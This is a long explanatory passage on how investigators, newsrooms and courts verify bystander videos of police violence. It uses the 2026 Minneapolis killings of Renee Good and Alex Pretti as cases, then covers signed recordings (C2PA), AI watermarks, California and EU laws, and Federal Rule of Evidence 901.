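The best-known standard for this work is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office released in 2020. They wrote it mainly for people who use online material to investigate atrocities. Investigators who follow it examine an item's source, the file itself and the content. Newsrooms follow a similar routine, which Poynter described using the Minnesota Star Tribune's work on the Minneapolis shootings as an example.

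After saving a copy, the investigator looks for the earliest upload. Reverse image searches on a few still frames often turn up older versions, and the poster's other uploads may show that they often share dubious material. This step also shows how many separate recordings exist. No two people shake a phone in the same way, so if two clips tilt and jolt at the same moments, they come from one recording, even if they are cropped differently.

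Next the investigator asks the person who filmed the video for the original file. Messaging apps usually compress video, so it is better to transfer the file by cable or through a file-sharing service. The original may also be longer than the posted clip, which can help resolve a complaint that the clip starts too late. This step is quicker if the file carries a signed history.

Investigators usually work out where a video was filmed by matching shopfronts, road markings and utility poles against street-level and satellite images. AI can also suggest a location. Bellingcat, an investigative group, tested 24 language models and found that Google's AI Mode did best, but its researchers still wanted a person to check the answer.

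Shadow length is a good way to detect a clip recorded at a different time of day than claimed. In Minneapolis in early January, if the sun is out, a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow nearly 8 metres long at 9.37 in the morning and a little over 5 metres long an hour later. Shadows are poor evidence of the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in early December. The investigator needs snow cover, roadworks, a poster or weather records to check that.

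Amanda Anderson of the Star Tribune synchronised clips from different angles by placing them on an editing timeline and lining up the spikes that each gunshot made in the sound. This method is accurate to within a few frames. Sound travels about 33 metres in a tenth of a second in cold air, so a phone that far from the gun records the shot three frames late at 30 frames a second. If an officer fires three times in under a second, an error of that size can change whether he appears to have been in front of a car or beside it when he fired. Investigators can correct for the delay once they know where each camera was.

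Gunshots can also show whether clips belong together. Stationary phones all record the same gaps between shots. If one records gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds and another records 0.5 and 0.2, the clips can't both be faithful recordings of the same shots.

The synchronised footage must then be consistent with body-camera and city video, emergency calls, radio traffic, bullet holes, wounds and cartridge cases. The investigator should use frames as the camera recorded them, since AI-enhanced stills contain invented detail. Ross fired three times and records showed four gunshot wounds on Good, but these counts need not conflict, because one bullet can pass through an arm and into the chest.

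Finally, the investigator writes down every step. The Berkeley Protocol recommends saving the web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page and the media file, along with who collected them and when. It also recommends a hash, a short string that software calculates from the file. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so anyone can later confirm that a copy matches the file the investigator saved, though the hash can't show that the video was true to begin with.

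Little of this needs expensive software. Henk van Ess, who wrote a guide to spotting AI-generated content for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, estimates that 60 to 70% of visual forensics is human work.

### Renee Good

On the morning of 7 January 2026, Good's SUV stood sideways across part of Portland Avenue. Her relatives said she and her wife, Becca, had just dropped their six-year-old at school and stopped to watch the immigration agents (Fortune, 2026). Video shows Good sounding her horn repeatedly. At 9:37:08 two agents from a pickup truck approached and ordered her out, and one reached through her open window. She reversed a few feet, then turned the wheels to the right and drove forward. Jonathan Ross had walked round to the front left of the SUV. At 9:37:13 he fired three shots in less than a second.

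The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, said that the vehicle had hit the agent and that a hospital had treated and released him. Officials later said he had internal bleeding in his torso. President Trump said that Good had run the agent over.

Ross, Becca Good and several bystanders had filmed the encounter, and the published reconstructions depended mainly on three views. In a grainy video from farther down the street, the SUV appears to strike Ross. But a distant camera gives little sense of depth, so a man just beside the front corner of a car can appear to be touching it. A second video, from immediately behind the SUV, resolved much of this uncertainty. The New York Times used it to show that Ross moved to the left of the car, opened fire while its wheels pointed away from him and kept shooting as it passed. The Times and ABC News both concluded that the first shot went through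 the windscreen and the other two through the driver's side window.

The third view, from Ross's own phone, became public on 9 January but did not settle the remaining dispute over whether the car touched him at all. The Times of London said that the front corner clipped him. The Associated Press, the Washington Post and others found that the phone recorded no contact, because the camera jerked towards the sky at that moment. The Post, the BBC and Bellingcat judged that the videos do not clearly show whether the car struck him. So the footage disproves the claim that Good ran Ross over, but does not rule out a glancing contact. The Star Tribune noted that the incident reports do not record Ross needing medical attention at the scene.

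News organisations also differed over what they could report when there was a gap between clips. The New York Times reported that Ross drove away from the scene, a claim the Star Tribune held back. The Times may have had a better clip, or it may have accepted a weaker link between clips.

Both sides relied on the same recordings. Governor Tim Walz and Mayor Jacob Frey cited the videos when they rejected the official explanation. Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, cited them in Ross's defence, saying that "everybody can watch the videos" and see a car attacking him.

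### Alex Pretti

Seventeen days later, on 24 January, Pretti was filming immigration officers on Nicollet Avenue and directing traffic. He was a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse with a permit to carry a handgun. The Department of Homeland Security said he approached officers with a handgun and that an agent fired defensive shots after trying to disarm him. Its spokeswoman said it looked as though he wanted to "massacre law enforcement".

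Several people had filmed from different positions, and this time the reconstructions agreed on nearly everything important. Pretti had a phone in his right hand and nothing in his left. An officer pushed a woman over, Pretti put his arms around her, and officers pepper-sprayed him and forced him to the ground. One of them took the gun from his holster and moved away with it, and about a second later another fired. MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* names the shooters as Jesus Ochoa, a Border Patrol agent, and Raymundo Gutierrez, a Customs and Border Protection officer. The New York Times counted ten shots in five seconds, the last six while Pretti lay motionless. Two witnesses swore he had not brandished a gun.

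Government body-camera footage supported part of this sequence. On 27 January, Customs and Border Protection sent Congress a report drawing on a preliminary review of the footage. It described one Border Patrol agent yelling several times that Pretti had a gun, with the first shot following about five seconds later. The Times measured a close interval from bystanders' phone recordings. Recordings from opposite sides of a dispute corroborate each other more strongly than recordings from two bystanders who share an opinion of the agents.

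The first shooter had a line of sight to the officer who removed the gun, but no camera can show whether he noticed. Under the reasonable-officer standard, a lawyer defending him would probably focus on that one second and on the shouts about a gun.

Other recordings could still add to the account. The department said body cameras had captured the shooting from at least four angles. Pretti's own phone may hold the closest view, and the department reportedly had that too. One civilian said agents took nearly two dozen witnesses to a federal building and held them for hours, which makes it harder for others to find the people who filmed.

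### Investigations and lawsuits

Minnesota investigators depended heavily on the public's recordings because the federal government withheld its own. On 8 January the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension said the FBI had cut off its access to the evidence in Good's case. The next day the county attorney, Mary Moriarty, and the state's attorney general asked residents to send in videos, photographs and accounts. At the scene of Pretti's death, federal officers kept state investigators out even though the investigators had a judge's warrant. A federal judge ordered the government to preserve the evidence, then lifted the order nine days later after finding that the government was unlikely to destroy or alter any. In February the FBI formally refused to share its evidence.

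The state and the county sued in March. In July federal prosecutors turned over key evidence in both killings, according to WPLG's *Feds turn over evidence in Renee Good and Alex Pretti killings* (2026). Wermus (2026) reported in *Metro Surge shootings* that the evidence came on hard drives, which also covered the shooting of a third person, Julio Sosa-Celis. The drives contain body-camera footage and agents' statements, and the state also has Good's car. Investigators can now check the phone videos against the bullet hole in its windscreen, six months after journalists published their reconstructions.

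On the federal side, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division declined to investigate Good's death, and more than a dozen federal prosecutors resigned. The department did open a civil rights investigation into Pretti's, according to MPR News' *Feds open civil rights probe into Alex Pretti killing* (2026). But by the end of August the administration had not charged any agent over the Minneapolis shootings, as Kurtz (2026) noted in *What Happened to Promised Federal Charges Against That Freed ICE Agent?*

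State investigations of the agents in both killings were under way in August (Blume, 2026, *ICE shootings*), and in October Blume (2026, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*) described them as far from over. No prosecutor appears to have charged Ross, Ochoa or Gutierrez by early December 2026. The families have turned to civil law and public pressure. On 1 October, Good's family sued the government and several immigration officials for wrongful death (AP, 2026, *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing*). Hoggard (2026, *'Our entire universe was destroyed'*) counted two lawsuits, which also allege constitutional violations. Later that month, Pretti's parents accused the Justice Department of violating their rights under a federal victims' law (Edwards and Wild, 2026, *Alex Pretti’s family say they have no answers*). His father, Michael Pretti, had said in August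 that "the videos are pretty clear," but the family wanted accountability.

Minnesota indicted an agent, Christian Castro, in only one of the three Minneapolis shootings, that of Sosa-Celis. A city camera had contradicted the official account of that shooting. Local officials controlled the camera, and the false account was itself a possible crime, so prosecutors had an easier case than in the two killings. Federal officers can also claim immunity from state prosecution if their duties authorised what they did and they reasonably thought it necessary. Video of Good's SUV or Pretti's last seconds from more angles would not remove that defence.

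### One witness, one group or one forger

Minneapolis was an easy test of the method, because many people filmed and nobody denied that the shootings had happened. When only one person films, as is often the case, evidence that doesn't depend on her clip can corroborate it in place of a second video. If the emergency-call log and the man's injuries are each five times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't, for reasons unconnected with the video, the odds rise from 1 to 2 to 12.5 to 1, the same as with three clips. Her testimony is valuable because a lawyer can question her, but it isn't independent of her video, since someone who forged a video would also lie about it.

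The background of a clip may show other cameras that could have recorded the same event, such as doorbell cameras, shop cameras and bystanders' phones. An investigator should ask for their footage quickly, because many systems record over it within days or weeks. If a working camera faced the spot and recorded an empty pavement, the event probably didn't happen there at that time, however realistic the clip looks.

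Footage that all comes from one group can still be good evidence. If six volunteers who watch immigration agents together film an arrest on six phones, their recordings have to agree on every footstep and shout, which is hard to fake. The weakness is selection, because all six may have started filming when an agent pushed someone and left out the minute before, or the group may have published only the four clips that helped its case. An investigator should ask each person for the complete file and chart when each recording starts and stops. Police footage has the same weakness. Four body cameras from one agency provide four angles, but the agency controls all the footage, and if it releases only two of the recordings, the public should wonder about the others.

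Matching fakes are the hardest case because one forger could imitate the agreement that makes several recordings convincing. ReCamMaster, a research model from 2025, takes an existing video and generates the same scene from a new camera path. A forger could use it to turn one fake clip into a second that appears to come from another camera.

The earlier calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose each clip would appear half the time if the blow happened and a tenth of the time if it didn't, a ratio of 5 to 1. Three independent clips then multiply the odds by 125. Now add a 1% chance that somebody would fake a matching set of three if the blow never happened. This reduces the multiplier to about 11 and the chance that the blow happened from 93% to 53%. If the chance of a fake set is 0.1%, the chance that the blow happened is still 86%. Nobody has measured how often people fake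 matching sets of police videos, and the rate would differ between an unknown arrest and one that millions of people are arguing about.

Investigators can still catch a matching set of fakes, mainly by checking what the forger had to invent. A second angle shows parts of the street that the first camera missed, and investigators can compare them with street-level photos or the street itself. Positions must agree in three dimensions, so if one view puts the officer's knee beside a drain cover, the other must too. Sound should reach each phone after a delay that fits the phone's distance from the source. These checks work best on long, clear clips, and fakes from better generators will pass more of them.

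Extra camera angles are easier to fake than the people who filmed them. Three genuine clips can normally be traced to three phones, whose owners can say where they stood and who else was there. A forger would need accomplices willing to repeat the lie to a reporter or in court. Real witnesses who fear the police may refuse to come forward, so anonymity alone doesn't prove that the clips are fake. An agency that calls the videos fake can often check that claim against its own camera footage and dispatch records. If it has footage and won't release it, its claim deserves less weight.

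## Signed recordings and watermarks

Tracing several phones and their owners can take days, and a bystander who filmed alone has no second clip to compare with hers. Some cameras now attach a signed record to each file when they create it, and anyone with the right software can check that record in seconds. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and three others founded in 2021, writes the main standard for these records and calls them Content Credentials.

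### How a phone signs a recording

C2PA's specification uses a phone or camera signing a photograph as its example. Video works in much the same way:

1. The phone calculates a hash of the file, the same kind of short string that investigators use to show that a saved copy has not changed. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file.
2. It writes a set of statements about the recording, called assertions. The hash is compulsory, and so is a list of actions such as "created". Other assertions can give the time, the place, the model of phone and any use of AI.
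3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the phone holds.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an organisation on C2PA's trust list vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine product.
5. It adds a time-stamp from a trusted clock. Without one, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires.

To check a recording, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, tests the signature with the public key, and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. Changing a single frame or one word of the assertions makes the check fail.

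Small numbers show why a forger can't simply write a new signature. RSA is one of the methods the standard allows. Suppose that the phone's private key is 7, its public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of the claim is 4. To sign, the phone raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 33 × 496 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The viewer's software has only the public key. It raises the signature to the power 3 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

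16³ = 4,096 = 33 × 124 + 4, which gives back the hash, 4.

If somebody alters the video, the hash of the claim changes, say to 5. The old signature gives 4, so the check fails. To sign the altered version, the forger needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and finding it requires the private key. Anyone could work out the private key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice.

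### One clip, from the pavement to the newsroom

Suppose the woman who films two officers kneeling on a handcuffed man has a phone that signs video. Her 95-second video carries one record, which ties it to a genuine camera app and a time.

She trims the video to 40 seconds before posting it. An editing app that supports the standard writes a second record for the shorter clip, lists the trim as an action, names the 95-second video as an "ingredient" and copies in the phone's record. Then it signs the result with its own key. A viewer can fully check the app's record but can't fully check the phone's, because the phone's hash covers all 95 seconds of video and most of that is gone. According to C2PA's explainer, the viewer instead has the editing app's note that the phone's record was valid at the time of the trim. The viewer therefore has to trust the app as well as the phone.

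Many editing apps don't support the standard for signed recordings. If someone edits a video in one of them, the phone's signed record may disappear, or it may stay in the file and fail the check. A failed check doesn't show whether the person cut off the first minute or a forger altered an officer's hands.

Then she posts the clip. The platform re-encodes the video to suit different screens, so the hash no longer matches, and it often discards the record as well. A reporter who downloads a copy gets 40 seconds of video without that record.

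The reporter finds the woman and asks for her original, as with any other clip. This time the 95-second file comes with the phone's record. The reporter loads it into a public checking tool and learns in seconds that a phone's camera app signed the file that evening and that nobody has altered it since. The signature saves the reporter a good deal of work, but it doesn't help the thousands of people who saw the post.

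Publishing creates another problem because the record may include where and exactly when she was filming. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, recommends that newsrooms remove the data that arrives with a clip and sign the published version themselves, a practice it calls "clean slate stamping". Readers can then confirm that the newsroom published the clip, but they have to rely on the newsroom's assurance that a phone recorded it.

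### What a valid signature proves

C2PA (2025) stresses that Content Credentials do not establish whether the information in them is true. A valid signature supports only some claims about the woman's clip.

| Claim about the clip | Does a valid signature from the phone support it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file since the phone signed it | Yes | Nothing more needed |
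| The file existed by that evening | Yes, with a trusted time-stamp | The time of the first upload |
| A camera recorded it, not an AI generator | Yes, unless someone has got round the phone's security | Other recordings of the same street |
| The woman filmed it | No, the signature belongs to the phone's software | Her testimony |
| The arrest was real | No | Dispatch records, injuries, witnesses |
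| The officers had no reason to use force | No | Earlier footage, evidence on police policy |

If friends in hired uniforms act out a beating and film it on a phone that signs its recordings, every check will succeed, because the file is an unaltered recording from a real camera. The checks will also succeed if someone uses the phone to film an AI-generated arrest playing on a monitor. Depth measurements can help detect a filmed monitor, because the screen is flat. The specification allows for a depth map, and Sony's system for news photographers records depth for this reason. But a phone without that feature will sign a film of a screen like any other recording.

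A signature's reliability also depends on the device that made it. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera could sign an image it had not captured. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The system is meant to handle such failures by revoking certificates, but this also removes support for genuine photographs taken with those cameras.

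C2PA now runs a programme that tests products and records their security level in the certificate. Google's camera app on the Pixel 10 has the highest level defined so far. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that a security chip creates and stores the signing keys. Before Google issues a certificate, its servers check that the request comes from a genuine phone running approved software.

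Apple thinks C2PA is not enough because it remains open to compromise, according to *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro’s new Reference Image camera mode* (Mendes, 2026). Apple's alternative signs the data earlier, in the image sensor, and sends it to Apple's servers, which turn it into an image that nobody can alter, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). This leaves less room for a compromised app to swap in a different picture. Apple promises that the result is a real photograph taken by a real iPhone sensor at a specific time (MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026)), but a photograph of a monitor would also meet that description.

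### What a watermark can and can't show

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. Google's SynthID changes the picture in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can. Because the signal is in the picture, it may survive a screenshot or an upload that would destroy a signed record. However, a watermark carries much less information than a signed record, and usually indicates only which company's tools produced the file.

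OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, alongside Content Credentials, and opened a public tool called Verify that looks for both. In July it added audio, and in October it began extending the work to text in the European Union, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Verify does not accept video, so a reporter could test a still from an arrest clip but not the clip itself.

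OpenAI's image verification tool recognises only the company's own output. iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI’s image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images* reports that the tool identified both ChatGPT images but could not verify a portrait made with Google's Gemini, even though Google also uses SynthID.

OpenAI warns that a file could have come from its tools even if Verify finds nothing. An older model may have made it, or compression may have damaged the mark. The file could also have come from a competitor or from an open-weights model with no watermark. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, and that 60% of the fakes carry a mark that a reporter can detect. The reporter identifies 30 fakes, which leaves 20 among the other 970 clips, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a clip is fake from 5% to about 2%. This overstates the drop, because someone who sets out to frame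 an officer will prefer a generator that leaves no mark.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one, but it shows only that an AI tool processed the file. The event may still have happened. If a protester asks a chatbot to brighten a genuine still of an arrest, the new image can carry the same mark as an invented one. Someone who wants to discredit a real recording could point to an enhanced copy of it, like Senator Durbin's still of the Pretti shooting. IPTC notes that watermark detectors also occasionally miss marks or report ones that aren't there.

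Watermarks can help viewers recover the signed record of genuine footage after a platform strips it. A camera or editing app can hide an identification number in the picture and store a copy of the record in an online database. A viewer's software can then read the number and retrieve the copy. C2PA calls these durable Content Credentials. They could give the people who saw the woman's post the signed record that only the reporter had, if her phone, her editing app and the viewers' software all supported them.

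### Which devices sign, and which platforms keep the record

Most bystanders still film on phones that don't sign video. By December 2026 the main devices stood as follows.

| Device | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from the built-in camera app, and video under an update announced in May 2026 |
| Google Pixel 8 and 9 | Video, under the same update |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | Photos, if the user chooses Reference mode |
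| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Images that someone has edited with AI |
| Some professional cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony | Photos; one Sony camcorder signs video |
| Police body cameras | None on IPTC's July 2026 list of public users of the standard |

The Pixel update matters most for filming the police. Google said on 19 May that the update would arrive within weeks, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). Google's help pages now explain how to read a video's credentials in Google Photos, which lists the most recent signer first. Someone who opened the woman's trimmed clip there would see the editing app's maker listed above the phone's maker.

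Apple's feature is less useful on the street, because a bystander who sees officers throw a man to the ground is unlikely to stop to select a special mode for still photographs.

C2PA extended its standard to live video in February 2026, but as of July, IPTC knew of no live-streaming service in regular use that had adopted it. Livestreaming protects a recording if an officer seizes the phone, because a copy is already online. For now, someone recording an arrest has to choose between that protection and a signature, unless the phone can save a signed copy while streaming.

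Platforms are the weakest part of the system, and C2PA acknowledges that they commonly remove or break the records. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" pin on images and videos uploaded with valid records, but the copy of an image it shows no longer contains the record, so viewers can't check it themselves. TikTok reads the record on upload and uses it to label AI-generated videos. YouTube uses it to tell viewers that a camera captured a video.

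Platforms don't always label AI-generated videos, even when the files carry Content Credentials. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded one such video to eight large platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. Labels also don't carry over when people copy a video to another platform, as happened when the AI-generated clip of police at a polling station moved from TikTok to X. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and others (C2PA). Several of the companies that write the standard also run platforms that could preserve the records.

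### Apps that people can use on ordinary phones

Human-rights groups were building tools for this purpose before C2PA existed. The Guardian Project, which develops privacy software, and WITNESS launched ProofMode in 2017 as a free app for ordinary phones. When the user takes a photo or video, ProofMode calculates a hash, records the time, location and other readings from the phone, and signs this data with a key created on the device. It stores the data in separate files and leaves the recording unchanged. The user decides when to share the files and can leave out the location.

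ProofMode's main limitation is that no outside organisation vouches for its signing key. A checker can confirm that the file has not changed since a phone signed it, but not that a genuine camera app made the recording. The app can send the file's hash to an independent time-stamping service, which at least prevents anyone from making the file later and backdating it. Newer versions can also write Content Credentials.

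eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, gives users less control and stronger proof. People have to film inside the app, so they can't bring in a video from elsewhere. The app records the time, location and nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks, then encrypts the file. When the user sends it, a copy goes to a secure server, where eyeWitness can document everyone who handles it afterwards. Users don't have to give a name. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders in a trial that used photographs from the app. But eyeWitness's lawyers concentrate on war crimes and other international crimes, and a violent arrest in an American city will usually fall outside their work.

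Both apps require planning ahead. A volunteer who regularly watches immigration agents can install one and practise with it, but a passer-by like Darnella Frazier or Feidin Santana will use whatever camera opens first. ProofMode partly solves this because it can run in the background and create its notes for videos from the phone's normal camera, though it must still be installed before the arrest.

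Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford and the University of Southern California, works mostly on files that already exist. In a project with the news site The Grio and Stanford's Big Local News, it archived four videos that the city of Memphis had released after police fatally beat Tyre Nichols in January 2023. Starling Lab's *Narrative Watch* describes how staff hashed and signed each file, recorded the hashes on public blockchains and stored copies across a network of independent computers. If the city replaced a video or took it down, anyone could check their own copy against the recorded hash.

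The lab could not sign the footage as it was recorded, because the cameras and the first copies belonged to the police. Its signature shows what Memphis published, but not whether the city had cut anything beforehand. Similarly, if a journalist hashes a bystander's clip a day after it appeared, the hash cannot show whether the clip had already been edited. Hashing late is still useful because it records the file's contents before anyone has a reason to dispute them.

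### California and the European Union

Two sets of laws now push companies towards marking AI output, and one of them will reach cameras.

The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, offer users a visible label and provide a free tool that checks for the hidden one. The tool must not reveal personal data that it finds in a file. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies:

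- From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users whether a file carries data indicating that AI or a camera made it, if that data follows a widely adopted standard. They must not knowingly strip such data where keeping it is technically feasible.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of new recording devices for sale in California must give users the option of a hidden disclosure that names the manufacturer, the device and the time. The devices must embed disclosures by default, again as far as is technically feasible.

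The platform rule could help people who film the police more than any new phone, because it addresses the step at which the woman's clip lost its history. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as feasible. When a platform re-encodes a video, it has to write and sign a new record for the new version, which is possible but takes work. The law's definition of a recording device appears broad enough to cover body cameras, so police footage may start to carry the same kind of record as the public's.

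Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but a deal between the European Parliament and EU governments in May gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The accompanying code of practice recommends using both signed data and watermarks, according to IPTC.

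Article 50 doesn't require people to label fake arrest videos they make in a purely personal capacity, although the company behind the generator still has to mark the file. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, so a police force legally authorised to deceive a suspect with synthetic media doesn't have to label it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require cameras to sign genuine recordings. Labelling only the fakes can cause harm, because people tend to assume that anything without an AI label is real. Lynch and Hanna write that Google signs ordinary photographs as well for this reason.

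### Objections from people who film

In *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), WITNESS warned that systems for proving authenticity could expose or exclude the people who most need to be believed. WITNESS has since worked within C2PA on the harms its standard might cause.

The details that make a record convincing can also help an officer work out who was filming. Ramsey Orta said that police targeted him for recording Eric Garner's death, and agents injured Julian Pecora Cardenas while he was livestreaming. C2PA's standard does not require a name, and Google's Pixel 10 goes further by using a new key and certificate for every photograph, so nobody can use the signatures to link an anonymous picture to one posted under a real name. Google's servers check the phone without asking for an account, and Google says they don't keep data, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user.

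These measures don't hide a location the user has left in the file, or the window she was obviously filming from. Durable credentials add another risk, since each company that stores the records sets its own privacy policy and might have to comply with a court order. C2PA's explainer describes a hypothetical case in which a human-rights defender films police violence and an organisation then redacts the defender's details while keeping the signature valid. The standard allows this, but IPTC says few tools do it well yet.

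For now, the practical answer is for the woman to prove who she is to a newsroom or lawyer she trusts, who signs the public version and keeps her name private. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, says, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." Someone who trusts no intermediary has to give up either complete anonymity or verification.

Access to phones that sign recordings is also unequal. These phones are mostly recent and expensive, and people who live where police use force most often may have old or cheap ones. The standard and ProofMode are free, though, and Google's video update covers phones from 2023. California's device rule should spread signing further, but it applies only to new models from 2028, and people will keep using older phones for years. Free apps don't close the whole gap, because an app can reach the highest security level only on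 a phone with the right hardware.

If signing becomes common, people may start to treat unsigned clips as fake. C2PA says that nobody should judge a file only by whether it has credentials. IPTC, which promotes the same technology, hopes that a missing record will eventually be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. Arithmetic shows how both positions could be right at different times. Suppose that 50 of the same 1,000 clips are fake and that no fake carries a valid signature.

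| Genuine clips that reach the viewer with a valid signature | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

Platforms now remove most records, so a missing signature means almost nothing. If 99% of genuine clips arrived signed, a missing signature would be strong evidence of a fake, and the few honest people without a signing phone would be wrongly doubted. To avoid this, viewers should consider the particular person rather than the average. If the woman's phone can't sign, all her clips will be unsigned whether they are real or not, so the missing signature should leave the chance that a clip is fake at 5%. A reporter who knows what phone she has can reason this way, but a stranger scrolling past the clip can't, and an officer who wants to dismiss it won't bring this up.

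Police forces could also end up with better proof than the public. Large agencies use storage systems, such as Axon's, that hash footage on upload and log everyone who opens it, while a messaging app may have compressed a bystander's clip before it reaches court. But in 2018 the security researcher Josh Mitchell examined body cameras from five makers and found that an attacker could download footage from four of them, alter it and put it back without leaving a sign. A log that the agency controls also proves less to outsiders than a signature that anyone can check.

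Signing at capture would in some ways constrain the police more than help them. If a body camera signed each video and the agency had to release the signed original, a cut would either break the signature or appear in the record. The public could then tell if an agency had released only four minutes of a nine-minute recording. The agency could still withhold the file or release it a year late, and a signature wouldn't show what the camera's angle left out.

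Authentic footage also does not settle what happened. The Starling Lab project showed body-camera video from three cities to ten criminal-justice experts. They agreed on whether officers gave orders and whether there was a foot chase. In most cases they disagreed on whether the person obeyed or tried to back away, and they had the most trouble deciding whether the person was holding anything.

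## How courts authenticate a video

A judge must admit a recording before jurors can watch it. The party offering the recording must authenticate it, most often by calling someone who saw the event. Without such a witness, one court might admit a genuine recording that another would exclude.

### What Rule 901 asks for

Under Rule 901(a), a party offering a video in federal court needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the video is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the video is probably genuine. The committee notes in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) put authentication among the questions that judges handle this way. In Huddleston v. United States (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge answering such a question does not weigh the witnesses' credibility.

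A judge might find the woman who filmed an arrest evasive and think there is a 30% chance that her clip is genuine. If reasonable jurors could believe her, the judge should still rule that there is enough evidence that the clip is authentic for them to see it.

If the judge admits the clip, the jurors decide how much weight to give it. The officers' lawyer can cross-examine the woman and argue that she staged the scene, and the jurors may ignore the clip. If the judge excludes it, they never see it, so a dispute over admission can decide a case.

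Rule 901 applies only in court. For example, St. Louis police fired an officer and his partner over footage that a judge never admitted, according to Techdirt's *Cops And Union Rep Lie About What Video Shows* (2013).

### Who can use which route

Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of sufficient evidence and leaves room for others. Three of them cover most videos:

- A witness with knowledge testifies that the video shows what happened. The witness need not be the person who filmed it.
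- The judge considers the video's distinctive characteristics along with the circumstances. A shopfront, a badge number or a remark that only someone present could have known about may be enough.
- Somebody describes the process or system that made the recording and shows that it produces accurate results.

Police authenticate video from fixed cameras by showing that the camera system works accurately. In a drug case, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the use of pole-camera video as evidence. An agent had testified that the camera worked accurately throughout the investigation and that the video matched what he saw through it, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Cejas* (2014). The judges also stressed that the defendants gave no reason to think anyone had spliced or altered the video, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Testimony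 properly authenticates video* reported.

Lawyers seldom rely on this route alone. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed it. The party offering the evidence had used the route in only two of them, and 13 mentioned a witness with knowledge as another option. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19. Judges rarely write opinions about undisputed evidence, so the route may be more common in practice.

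Rule 902 lets a written certificate replace a live witness for some items. Since December 2017, the rule has covered records that an electronic system generates and data that someone copies from a device. For a copy, a qualified person can certify that its hash matches the original's. The certificate must contain information that would be enough to authenticate the item if the certifier gave it as live testimony, and the other side must get advance notice. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that the certificate should state the certifier's qualifications and the process they followed.

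| Route | The person who filmed | Someone who found the clip online | A police department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness with knowledge | Yes | Only by finding someone who was there | Yes, an officer who was there |
| Distinctive characteristics | Yes, though she rarely needs it | Yes, usually the main route | Yes |
| Reliable recording system | Possible, with evidence about the phone | Rarely, because the device is unknown | Yes, through a technician |
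| Rule 902 certificate | For an exact copy of her file | For how they captured the page | For copies and camera-system records |
| Public record from the office that keeps it | No | No | Yes |

The last row, on public records, favors the police. According to the committee notes, proof that a record came from the proper office's custody is normally enough to authenticate it. A department may therefore be able to authenticate body-camera footage through a records clerk who never saw the arrest.

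### New York's stricter test

New York has its own evidence law, and its highest court applies a stricter test to video. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Chief Judge Rowan Wilson (2026) wrote for a 4–3 majority that rejected three videos on 17 February. The videos came from a stranger, as clips of the police often do, though the case did not involve police misconduct.

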